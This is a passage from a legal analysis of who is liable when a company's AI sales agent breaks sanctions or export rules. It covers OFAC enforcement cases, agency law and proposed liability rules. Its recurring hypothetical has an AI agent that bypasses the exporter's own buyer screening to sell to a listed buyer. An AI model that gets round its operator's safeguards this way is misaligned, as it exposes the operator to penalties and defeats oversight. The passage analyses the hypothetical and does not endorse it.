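Tax cases suggest asking who controlled the sale, who benefited from it and who bore the risk. The exporter controlled the sale, because it instructed the agent and could have stopped it. It also received the price and would have lost money if the reseller had not paid. These answers are the same in all four test cases, including the unforeseen one, which neither innocent agency nor willful blindness covers.

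In the ordered case, the reseller resembles the Millers, because the real buyer was settled before the reseller took title. In the other cases, a court would need evidence about the reseller's own role, such as whether it had other customers for the goods or set its own price. Sanctions law has its own rules for resale chains.

However, these questions identify the company as the seller. The manager did not receive the price and bore none of the commercial risk, except perhaps through a bonus. A court that looked through the arrangement would learn whose sale it was, but not whether the manager deserved punishment.

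A court also needs more than an accurate description of the sale to punish someone. When Gregory lost, she owed the tax she would have owed without Averill, but she was not imprisoned. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts resolve real doubts about its wording in the defendant's favour. In this respect, criminal law stays close to the approach in Duke of Westminster. Aldridge's objection to innocent agency would apply if judges convicted people who had kept to the words of a prohibition but defeated its purpose.

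In *James v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court treated liability for tax separately from punishment for evading it. A union official had embezzled more than $738,000 and had not reported it as income. The court overruled its own 1946 decision and held that embezzled money is taxable. But it threw out his conviction for tax evasion, because he could not have willfully evaded a tax that nobody owed under the earlier decision. In *Halifax* (2006), a case on value added tax, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that authorities may recover tax from an abusive scheme but need a clear and unambiguous legal basis to impose a penalty.

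### Could civil penalties go further?

Civil penalties fall between a tax bill and a conviction. The American 20% and 40% penalties combine a test of substance with strict liability, so a legislature could write something similar for AI agents. The fairness of such penalties is disputed. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) summarises the objections of industry groups that supported the company's request for a rehearing. The American Forest & Paper Association counted four competing standards for when the economic substance doctrine is relevant: the trial court's, the appeal majority's, the dissent's and the Tax Court's. It argued that people who rely in good faith on the wording of the tax code cannot foresee which standard will apply, and so face strict penalties without fair notice.

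Liberty Global is a weak example of a taxpayer that had no warning. It monitored the Treasury's plans closely, and its executives had heard that new regulations might close the gap retroactively. The association's point about other taxpayers is stronger. A company that makes a reasonable mistake about an unsettled standard still pays the penalty, because Congress removed the usual defence of reasonable cause.

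American courts tolerate vaguer rules when the penalty is civil because the consequences of imprecision are less severe, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). However, courts do not always accept the civil label. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights treated a tax surcharge of only 10% as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial.

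A civil rule for exporters could avoid most of the vagueness by naming the conduct it covers. It might treat a sale by a company's software as the company's sale, and a sale through a reseller with no real role as a sale to the final buyer. The company would give up its profit from any forbidden sale and pay an additional percentage. That percentage could be halved if the company reported the sale before an investigator asked about it. The Tax Court's ruling on late disclosure suggests that the statute should set that deadline.

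Such a rule would work well against the manager who set only a goal and the one who switched off the logs, because the government would not have to prove what either believed. The rule is harder to justify in the unforeseen case. Taking the profit is still reasonable, since the exporter should never have had the money. But the extra percentage would punish the exporter for something it had tried to prevent, and a legislature could waive it for companies that can use the agent's logs to prove they took precautions.

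## Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions law already has something close to a civil rule that makes an exporter responsible for sales made by its software. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, while export controls restrict the sale abroad of particular goods, such as those with military uses. Because banks and suppliers check the government's lists, a listed buyer can rarely buy in its own name, so it uses a relative, a shell company or a reseller in a third country. Officials in this field have had to think about intermediaries more than most, since a ban that covered only the named buyer would stop very few listed buyers.

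In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most sanctions. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes its main list, which contains thousands of names. Americans must freeze, or "block", any of a listed person's property that they hold, and generally may not deal with that person. The Commerce Department runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and keeps its own lists.

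### Violating, causing, evading and facilitating

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign trade and payments after declaring a national emergency. Section 1705 (U.S. Code, *Penalties*, 2023) makes it unlawful to "violate, attempt to violate, conspire to violate, or cause a violation" of any rule under the Act. The export-control statute (U.S. Code, *Penalties*) prohibits the same four acts.

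The verb "cause" extends the law to people whom the sanctions do not bind directly. In May 2026 the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million to settle a case over Iranian gas. According to OFAC (2026), the company bought the gas from a Dubai trader who passed it off as Omani and Iraqi, despite red flags that should have alerted the company to the gas's true origin. Adani paid through American banks, so in OFAC's view it caused those banks to break the sanctions. The banks need not have known about the gas. Causing a violation therefore works much as it does under section 2(b) of the criminal code, with the bank as the unwitting helper.

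Section 1705 is narrower than section 2(b) in one respect. It covers someone who causes "a violation" rather than "an act", and an AI agent cannot violate a rule that binds only persons. This should rarely help an operator, because an exporter whose agent makes a sale has itself made the sale, and OFAC can rely on the statute's first verb, "violate".

Conspiracy still requires two persons. OFAC (2024) reports that Aiotec, a Berlin company, paid $14.55 million to settle an allegation that it conspired to cause an American company to indirectly sell a plastics plant to Iran.

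The regulations under the Act add separate bans on evasion and facilitation. The Iran regulations prohibit any transaction that evades or avoids a prohibition, or that has the purpose of doing so. The first part of this ban does not depend on anyone's purpose, so it can apply to a route that an AI agent devised without a human plan. Under the facilitation ban, an American may not approve, finance or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that the American could not lawfully carry out. An American manager therefore cannot lawfully approve such a transaction when an AI agent makes it for the company's foreign subsidiary.

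OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a strict liability basis, even if the violator had no reason to know that the transaction was forbidden. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations. Prosecutions are rare, with 10 under section 1705 in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, according to TRAC's *Penalties*, a page of federal court statistics.

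### Ownership and proxies

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on any list. If one listed person owns 30% of a reseller and another owns 20%, Americans may not deal with the reseller. In the exporter's case, if the listed buyer owns half of the reseller, the first sale already breaks the ban, and OFAC does not have to trace the goods further. An AI agent that only checks names against the list would not detect that the reseller is blocked.

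The Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for its export lists in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. In September 2026 Willkie, a law firm, told exporters to check their screening because the rule was about to return.

An ownership threshold gives a listed person a reason to sell down to 49%, or to transfer everything to a friend, and carry on as before. OFAC penalized GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, over an arrangement of this kind. According to OFAC (2025), the firm's managers visited the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016, and he agreed to invest $20 million in an American company. The money came through a partnership in Guernsey. After that, the managers dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev.

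OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. GVA Capital then sought legal advice, and its lawyers wrongly concluded that the partnership was not blocked, because no sanctioned person nominally owned half of it. But they also warned that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. Over the next three years the firm transferred the investment once and tried three times to sell or distribute it, consulting Kerimov's nephew about the attempted sales. OFAC imposed the maximum penalty of $215,988,868. It found that the managers knew the money was Kerimov's and that the nephew spoke for him, so the formal ownership did not protect them.

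Like the exporter, GVA Capital was the hidden person's counterparty. If an AI agent had written on Kerimov's behalf instead of his nephew, the firm would have been in no better position, because OFAC relied on what GVA's managers knew about Kerimov, not on any wrongdoing by the messenger.

In March 2026 OFAC generalised from such cases in its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), which warns that a blocked person who gives up property only on paper still has an interest in it. In one example, an oligarch moved his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Signs of a sham, none of them decisive alone, include a price that no stranger would accept, a transfer just before or after the sanctions listing, a new owner with no relevant experience, and the old owner's continued involvement.

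The guidance does not mention AI agents, but its approach also works for them. Suppose a listed person transfers a company to a foundation and an AI agent starts managing the company. If the listed person can still rewrite the agent's instructions, that is continued involvement, just as in tax law the power to cancel a trust was "actual command" over the trust's property. The case is harder if nobody can change the program. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC could not block the unalterable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that disguises the origin of cryptocurrency, because they were not property.

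The law firm Davis Polk objects that the guidance erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. Businesses that could once calculate ownership percentages must now judge whether a sale was genuine. The objection has some merit, although OFAC states that the guidance has no legal force of its own and is meant for property in which a blocked person is known to have had an interest. If the exporter's reseller never had a listed owner, neither the 50 Percent Rule nor the guidance helps, and OFAC must look at where the goods were going.

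### The distributor in Dubai

Between 2008 and 2012, Epsilon Electronics, a Californian wholesaler of car stereos, made 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai. American rules ban exports to Iran, including exports to someone in a third country if the exporter knows or has "reason to know" that the goods are intended specifically for Iran. OFAC fined Epsilon $4,073,000. Epsilon replied that nobody had proved that any of the stereos reached Iran.

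In the D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), two of the three judges held that the government did not have to prove that the goods reached the sanctioned country. An exporter breaks the rule by shipping goods with reason to know that they are going there. The judges compared this with posting a birthday card to your brother, which you have sent even if it has not arrived. They also rejected Epsilon's claim that goods are exempt once they enter a distributor's general inventory.

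Most of the evidence of what Epsilon had reason to know was public. Asra's English-language website described its success in the Iranian market and listed only dealers in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own website. The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments.

All three judges told OFAC to reconsider the last five shipments. Around the time of those shipments, Epsilon's staff were exchanging emails with a manager at Asra who planned to open a shop in Dubai and worried that the local heat would affect the products. The emails might have been genuine, or they might have been a cover story, since both companies' dealings were already under investigation, but OFAC had not explained why it disbelieved them. Judge Silberman would have sent the whole case back, because OFAC's penalty notice left it unclear whether the goods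 had to reach Iran for Epsilon to be liable. Epsilon settled for $1.5 million in 2018.

Even within one trading relationship, a company can have reason to know about one shipment and not about the next. The same problem arises when an AI agent makes 200 sales in a morning, but "reason to know" is far easier to prove than the belief and deliberate avoidance that Global-Tech requires. OFAC could rely on a website that anyone at Epsilon could have read, without showing what anyone there believed. An exporter could likewise have read its AI agent's logs.

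### What exporters "know"

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations define knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts.

This definition is broader than the Global-Tech test because avoidance is one kind of evidence of awareness, not a separate requirement. This matters when no one monitors the agent, since a manager who simply leaves alarming alerts unread can have knowledge.

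The Model Penal Code's high-probability rule covers only existing facts, but the export definition of knowledge also covers a "future occurrence", which matters for the goal-only case. Under the export definition, a manager who thinks it 80% likely that the agent will sell to a listed buyer already counts as knowing it. One rule that uses this definition forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur.

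Guidance attached to the regulations lists red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain what the product is for, orders something that does not fit its line of business, offers cash for an expensive item, or declines the usual installation and training. An exporter who sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says. If there are red flags, the exporter has to inquire, and should hold back from the sale or consult the department if the answers do not resolve the doubt.

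The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind". Its example is a company that instructs its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the product's final use or destination. Writing the same instruction into an AI agent's prompt is also self-blinding. Such a policy does not protect the company, and officials usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. Prosecutors must still prove willfulness to get a criminal conviction.

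### The European test

Liability under EU sanctions depends more on the mental state of the person who helps to get round them. In Afrasiabi, decided in 2011, German prosecutors had charged three men over a furnace sent from Germany to a company in Tehran. They alleged that the company meant to use it to make missile parts for a listed organisation. EU law prohibited "knowingly and intentionally" taking part in activities whose object or effect was to circumvent the sanctions on Iran, and the German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what that meant.

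The Court of Justice held that the ban on circumvention covers activities that look lawful but frustrate the main prohibition. A person has the required mental state if they deliberately seek that result, or if they are aware that their participation may have it and accept that possibility.

In June 2024 the EU wrote this test into Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions against Russia. Awareness of a possibility is a much lower standard than the belief in a high probability required under Global-Tech. The manager who estimates that each of 200 sales has a 2% chance of reaching a listed buyer is plainly aware that any of them may reach one.

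Almost everyone who deploys an AI agent is aware that it may misbehave, so the test depends mostly on what counts as "accepting" that risk. A manager who sees the risk and carries on regardless has accepted it in the ordinary sense, but one who responds by installing serious screening has not. A court would find it harder to classify a manager who installs a crude filter and never checks whether it works.

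The EU rule still requires fault. Article 10 of the same regulation protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would infringe it. Member states set the penalties, and a 2024 directive requires them to criminalise intentional violations and, for military and dual-use goods, seriously negligent ones.

### The price of a $500,000 sale

OFAC calculates the base penalty for each violation according to whether the case is "egregious", or particularly serious, and whether the company reported itself before the authorities found out. In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives most weight to willfulness or recklessness and to the company's awareness of the conduct.

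The statutory maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the dollar figure, which normally rises every January but did not in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown had prevented the publication of the price data needed to calculate the increase.

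The maximum for the exporter's sale is $1 million, which is twice $500,000. The last column of the table shows what happens if an AI agent makes 25 sales of $20,000 instead.

| | Base penalty per violation | One sale of $500,000 | 25 sales of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | Half the value, up to $188,850 | $188,850 | $250,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-reported | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 | $377,700 | $625,000 |
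| Egregious, self-reported | Half the maximum | $500,000 | $4,721,250 |
| Egregious, not self-reported | The maximum | $1,000,000 | $9,442,500 |

In the first row, half the value of the single sale would be $250,000, but the cap reduces it. The schedule in the second row rises in steps, with $25,000 for a sale worth between $10,000 and $25,000 and the top figure for sales of $200,000 or more.

Dividing a transaction into small steps can make a sanctions penalty much larger, because even a tiny sale carries a maximum penalty of $377,700. In tax law, the same tactic can help a taxpayer if a judge examines each step alone. In Epsilon's case, OFAC treated the last five shipments as egregious because they followed a warning letter. Those shipments were worth $35,629 together, but their base penalty was $1.25 million, about 35 times their value. The 34 earlier shipments were worth nearly $3.4 million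 and had a base penalty of $2.8 million.

The rule of twice the value explains most of GVA Capital's penalty. The firm's four dealings were worth $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, a total of $107 million. OFAC imposed double that, $214 million, although three of the four were failed attempts. It imposed the other $1,988,868 because the firm failed for 28 months to hand over all the documents that OFAC had demanded.

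### The exporter's four sales

If the manager ordered the forbidden result, the exporter is liable for an egregious violation, and the manager can also go to prison if the prosecutor proves willfulness. The manager also meets the conditions for breaching Article 12, because they sought that result.

A manager who gives an AI agent only a goal gains much less from vagueness in OFAC's civil enforcement than in criminal law. OFAC does not have to prove willfulness, and it can argue that the exporter supplied goods to a listed buyer through a reseller. Whether the case is egregious depends on the warning signs. OFAC's enforcement guidelines define recklessness partly as a failure to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care". A manager who set a revenue target that lawful customers could hardly meet, and never asked how the agent met it, might be reckless under that definition. A criminal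 conviction remains unlikely without evidence that the manager expected forbidden sales.

In the unmonitored case, the guidelines fit the facts almost exactly. OFAC considers whether an arrangement was designed to "shield" the company from actual knowledge or had other, legitimate reasons. Switching off the logs after a warning looks like shielding, so the exporter probably faces the $1 million penalty. Doing so also made the lower penalties harder to get, because the exporter cannot report a sale it does not know about.

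Missing logs may themselves be a violation. OFAC requires companies to keep full and accurate records of every transaction subject to its rules for ten years. An invoice might satisfy that duty for an ordinary sale, but switching off an agent's logging could violate it if the logs were the only record of how the agent chose the buyer and agreed the terms. The maximum penalty for this violation is $73,011, much less than the penalty for the sale itself.

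Strict liability matters most when an AI agent violates sanctions in a way the seller did not foresee. The ban on supplying goods to a blocked person, or for that person's benefit, has no exception for sellers who took care. Nor is it a defence that the agent acted independently, since OFAC does not have to find that anyone in the chain had a guilty mind.

OFAC would probably not apply this reasoning to every manufacturer whose goods reach a listed buyer through several independent traders. The exporter is more closely connected to the sale, because its own agent bypassed the screening to make it.

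Screening then affects the amount of the penalty, because it is evidence that the company was neither reckless nor aware. That should keep the case out of the egregious rows, and OFAC can treat a good compliance programme as a mitigating factor. If the exporter also finds the sale in its logs and reports it first, the base penalty falls to $188,850. OFAC generally reduces the penalty for a first violation by up to a further 25%, which would bring it to about $141,600, and it can instead send only a cautionary letter. A careful exporter may pay less than a seventh of what the unmonitored exporter pays for an identical sale.

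These rules also remove most of the advantage that companies gain under Global-Tech by never monitoring their agents. OFAC does not generally require screening, but a company that does not screen is still liable for the sale and has little to offer in mitigation.

If nobody foresaw that an AI agent would circumvent sanctions, there is no criminal liability, because nobody acted willfully. Article 12 does not apply either, since a manager who kept serious screening in place did not accept the possibility of circumvention. American civil liability may also be unavailable if the prohibition concerns a country rather than a listed buyer, because the rule in Epsilon required reason to know that the goods were meant for Iran. If only the AI agent had information pointing to Iran, the exporter's liability could depend on whether the law treats the agent's information as the company's own.

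Civil penalties also fall mostly on companies. OFAC can penalise individuals, and in December 2025 it settled with a trustee who should have realised that a blocked person was controlling a family trust through a proxy. But a manager whose employer pays the penalty may lose only a bonus.

### Strict liability for every user

One objection to extending this model to everything an AI agent does is that strict liability suits a few licensed traders better than every user of an agent. An exporter or a bank knows that its business is regulated, can buy screening software, and can spread the cost of an occasional penalty over thousands of sales. Someone who asks an agent to find cheap garden furniture has none of these advantages, and may never learn that a listed person owns half of the shop.

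However, American sanctions already apply to that shopper, because they bind every citizen and permanent resident, wherever they live, and every company in the country. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports that IMG Academy, a sports school in Florida, paid $1.72 million over 89 apparent violations involving tuition and other payments from two sanctioned people. OFAC did not consider the case egregious.

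Ordinary people avoid sanctions penalties mainly because OFAC rarely pursues small mistakes. That protection may weaken as millions of agents make purchases on their own. Officials could examine only a fraction of the violations, and users could not predict which ones.

The objection is stronger against extending strict liability to other kinds of harm. Anyone can search OFAC's lists for free, so people have a way to comply even with a strict rule, although the 50 Percent Rule makes a search less reliable. No comparable list covers all the ways an agent might mislead a customer or copy protected work. Strict liability for those harms would make users responsible for the behaviour of software they cannot inspect. A legislature could reasonably impose strict liability for breaking prohibitions that an operator can check before the agent acts, and require some fault for the rest.

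## When a company answers for what its agent did and knew

When an exporter's human sales representative has information suggesting that a sale is connected to Iran, the law usually treats the exporter as having that information too. The law has long attributed employees' actions and knowledge to their companies, even when nobody in charge did anything wrong.

### Employees' acts and employees' knowledge

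Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong. The usual form, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), makes an employer liable for an employee's civil wrong. The claimant must show that the employer controlled the employee's work, or had the right to, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. A courier firm is liable if its employee hits a cyclist during a delivery, but usually not if the employee hits one after taking the van to the beach. The rule mostly excludes independent contractors, because their customers buy a result and do not direct the work.

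American federal courts also apply the rule to crimes, following a 1909 Supreme Court decision. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a local fund for attracting conventions. His manager had told him not to take part in any such boycott. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction anyway, because he had acted within the scope of his job. A human sales representative who evaded the exporter's buyer screening could make the exporter liable in the same way. English criminal law is narrower and generally requires a guilty mind in someone senior at the company.

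Knowledge follows a separate rule, called imputation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a principal has notice of a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. If a sales representative learns that a reseller's delivery address belongs to the listed buyer and tells nobody, the exporter still has notice of it. The rule has an exception for an agent who is working against the principal, such as a representative who takes bribes from the reseller.

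Imputation treats what a company's staff know as known to the company, even if they keep it to themselves. It therefore covers many of the same cases as willful blindness, without requiring proof of what any manager believed or avoided learning.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

Both rules require an agency relationship. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites the Restatement's definition, under which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Because software cannot legally consent, Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas for regulating AI rather than applying it directly.

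*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that an AI system would not be a suitable agent even if it had legal personality. A human agent owes the principal undivided loyalty, but an AI agent follows rules from its trainers, its host, the application developer and the user, and the developer's instructions override the user's.

On this view, the legal agent is the company that deploys the AI. The paper's example is LitAI, a literary agency whose software pitches manuscripts for new authors. LitAI is the author's agent and is fully responsible for what the software does. But the exporter runs the software on its own behalf, so by the same reasoning it is a seller using a tool, and there is no agent whose wrong it could answer for.

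Vicarious liability also depends on a wrong by the agent. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" for autonomous AI because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. Prosecutors face the same problem with aiding, because it requires someone else's crime. Imputing an AI agent's knowledge to the company is also difficult, because Kolt describes what such an agent "knows" as an open scientific question. For example, the exporter's agent may have stored the reseller's address without connecting it to the listed buyer.

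Earlier lawmakers held principals liable for the acts of intermediaries who were not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang recall that Roman law denied legal personality to enslaved people but made slaveholders liable for their business dealings. A slaveholder was liable in full if the enslaved person had followed his orders. Otherwise, if the dealings involved a fund he had given the enslaved person to manage, he was liable only up to the fund's value, so he could limit his losses by keeping the fund small.

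### The control problem

A rule that ties liability to control rewards people for exercising less control. Kolt takes this point from Matthew Oliver, who wrote in 2021 that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

The problem is real but narrower than it sounds, because American agency law depends on the employer's right to control the agent, whether or not the employer uses it. A manager who never opens the agent's logs still has the right to open them, and one who switched them off can switch them on again. To benefit, the exporter would have to give up the right itself. It might hire a vendor whose agent sells the goods in ways the exporter cannot influence, and call the vendor an independent contractor. Or it might release a program that nobody can change, like those behind Tornado Cash.

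A principal is also liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, the wrong would be the exporter's own failure to control its agent. The manager who switched off the screening would have made that failure easier to prove. But the claimant must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. If it applied, an operator could benefit from choosing an erratic agent.

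Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. A company would then gain nothing by staying passive, because its ability to prevent a sale does not depend on whether it tried. The exporter could have limited the agent to approved resellers or held large orders for a human to check. But the developer might meet both criteria equally well, since it has the test results, can change the model and may be much richer. The criteria therefore make it easier to identify who should pay than to decide how much each party should pay.

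### Four repairs

Where an offence requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI took reasonable care, instead of looking for a mental state in the machine. Where the law already imposes strict liability, they would keep it. They argue that the best reason for requiring a mental state is to protect human freedom. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, because a looser standard would scare people away from lawful speech. That reason does not apply to software, which has no freedom to lose and cannot be scared.

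The weakness in this argument is that the new standard binds people, who do have freedom to lose. A developer might withdraw a useful product, or an exporter might turn away lawful customers. Those losses may be acceptable when the remedy is compensation. In a criminal case, the standard would turn an offence of knowledge into one of negligence, a change that only a legislature should make. Kennedy's objection in Jewell would apply more strongly to that change than it did to willful blindness.

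Ayres and Balkin's paper supports two answers to the unforeseen case. If the test is reasonable care, an exporter with working screening and lawful instructions should win. But they also write that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a human representative had dodged the screening, the exporter could have been liable however careful it had been, so by that principle it should lose.

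Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep intent but define it by its function. Their example from contract law is Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking. His words and conduct had looked serious, and the buyer could rely on them. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and that courts can apply it to an AI's conduct without supposing that the AI has a mind. The court would then attribute the conduct to the humans or companies behind it. They propose five factors:

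1. *Autonomy and initiative.* Did the system choose its own means, without real-time human control?
2. *Goal persistence.* Did it adapt to obstacles and keep pursuing its objective?
3. *Inducement of reliance.* Did its design predictably lead people to trust it?
4. *Opacity.* Is its behaviour impossible to explain or reconstruct?
5. *Deployment context.* Was it working in a high-risk field, such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people?

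Under the autonomy factor, a greater departure from the human's original instruction strengthens rather than weakens the case for treating the system's behaviour as legally significant. A court may also draw an adverse inference against a defendant who controlled a system's deployment and cannot explain what the system did, so deleting the logs could hurt the defendant's case.

The persistence factor is less convincing in the unforeseen case. The agent got round an obstacle, which counts towards intent, but that obstacle was the exporter's own screening. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which an agent's task kept failing, and none of the agents drifted from its goal. Those results are evidence of how agents behave, but only weak evidence of what an operator wanted. A court using the factors would probably treat the forbidden sale as intentional in a civil case and attribute it to the exporter.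 Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might not count as intentional in criminal law, where they favour offences of recklessness and endangerment. The manager who kept the screening on should not be liable for those offences. But because the factors have no fixed weights, the exporter's lawyer could not predict the outcome with much confidence.

Mukherjee and Chang keep the existing offences and propose a method of proof, which they call operational agency. It treats the agent's goal, predictions and safeguards as evidence of human intent, foresight and care. A diagram of causes and effects connects these traits to the choices of developers, deployers and users. The claimant or prosecutor still has to prove everything the underlying law requires. In the unforeseen case, the exporter would probably escape any liability that depends on fault, because the lawful instructions and working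 safeguards would count in its favour.

Inferring the operator's intention from the agent's conduct is the hard part. In the pricing experiment described earlier, models told to avoid collusion charged more than models told only to maximise profit. A court that inferred intention from those prices would have concluded that the operators who told their models to avoid collusion were more likely to have intended it.

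The remaining repair applies respondeat superior to AI directly. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then answer for harm the algorithm causes, as it would for harm a human employee causes. The exporter would be liable in the unforeseen case, much as Hilton was, because selling was the agent's job and the sale served the exporter's business.

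Requiring "substantial control" brings back the control problem unless courts count a company's unused right to control the agent. When an offence requires a guilty mind, the agent also has none to attribute to the company. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions could supply the missing intent, so the two proposals may work better together.

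| Repair | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Exporter in the unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | That those who built or used the AI failed to take reasonable care | Not liable if care is the test; liable if the court treats the AI like a human employee |
| Intent as a function (Gervais and Nay) | That the five factors justify treating the act as intentional, and that it is attributable to the defendant | Probably liable in a civil case, but not in a criminal one |
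| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | The usual elements, with the AI's behaviour as evidence | Probably not liable where the law requires fault |
| Direct respondeat superior | That the company employed the AI, and that the act fell within its task and would have been a wrong if a human had done it | Liable |

Direct respondeat superior is the best answer to laundering by companies, because under it a company gains no legal advantage by replacing its staff with AI agents. Schneier (2026) warns in *AI and Liability* that if AI absolved employers of their mistakes, they would have little reason to hire human writers, lawyers or doctors. But the rule is hard on careful companies, and it makes only the employer liable, so a manager who wanted the forbidden sale would have to be charged based on their own conduct.

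### A chatbot and a search summary

Courts have so far avoided deciding whether AI can be a legal agent. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a traveller bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot told him he could claim its bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

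That ruling rests on negligence, which is closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach than to vicarious liability. Schneier sees it as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

The Munich regional court in Germany went further on 28 May 2026, holding Google responsible for its AI's false statements without requiring fault (LG München I, 2026). When users typed a publishing house's name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary at the top of the results then answered "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to another business, a connection found on none of the cited pages. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court held that the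 summary was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court also considered that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the cited pages had never made the false statements. The ruling is the clearest judicial answer yet to a company that blames its software. It is based on control over the system as a whole, which an operator still has even if it reads less of the output.

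The order is an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the ruling does not settle who would pay for past harm. Security Management reports that Google intends to appeal.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups the Munich decision with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees German courts converging. That may be premature, because a Berlin court ruled for a search operator four days after the Munich decision, in a case on trademarks and unfair competition, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The court reasoned that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The exporter could not use that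 argument, because its agent was selling the exporter's own goods.

### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades?

The leading case on a program's knowledge is Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's supply of market prices, and the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

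No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. It found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

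The majority could reasonably look to the programmer's mind because B2C2's program was deterministic and he had decided in advance how it would respond. Nobody decided in advance how the exporter's agent would respond. The developer has never heard of the reseller, and the manager did not write the model. In the unforeseen case, a court applying the majority's rule would find that nobody knew where the goods were going, while one following Lord Mance would ask what an honest exporter would have thought on seeing what the agent saw. His question is much better suited to AI agents, and it is close to the "reason to know" standard in export law.

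### When a vendor's software decides

Mobley v. Workday concerns a company that supplies hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday was not the employer, but American discrimination law also covers employers' agents.

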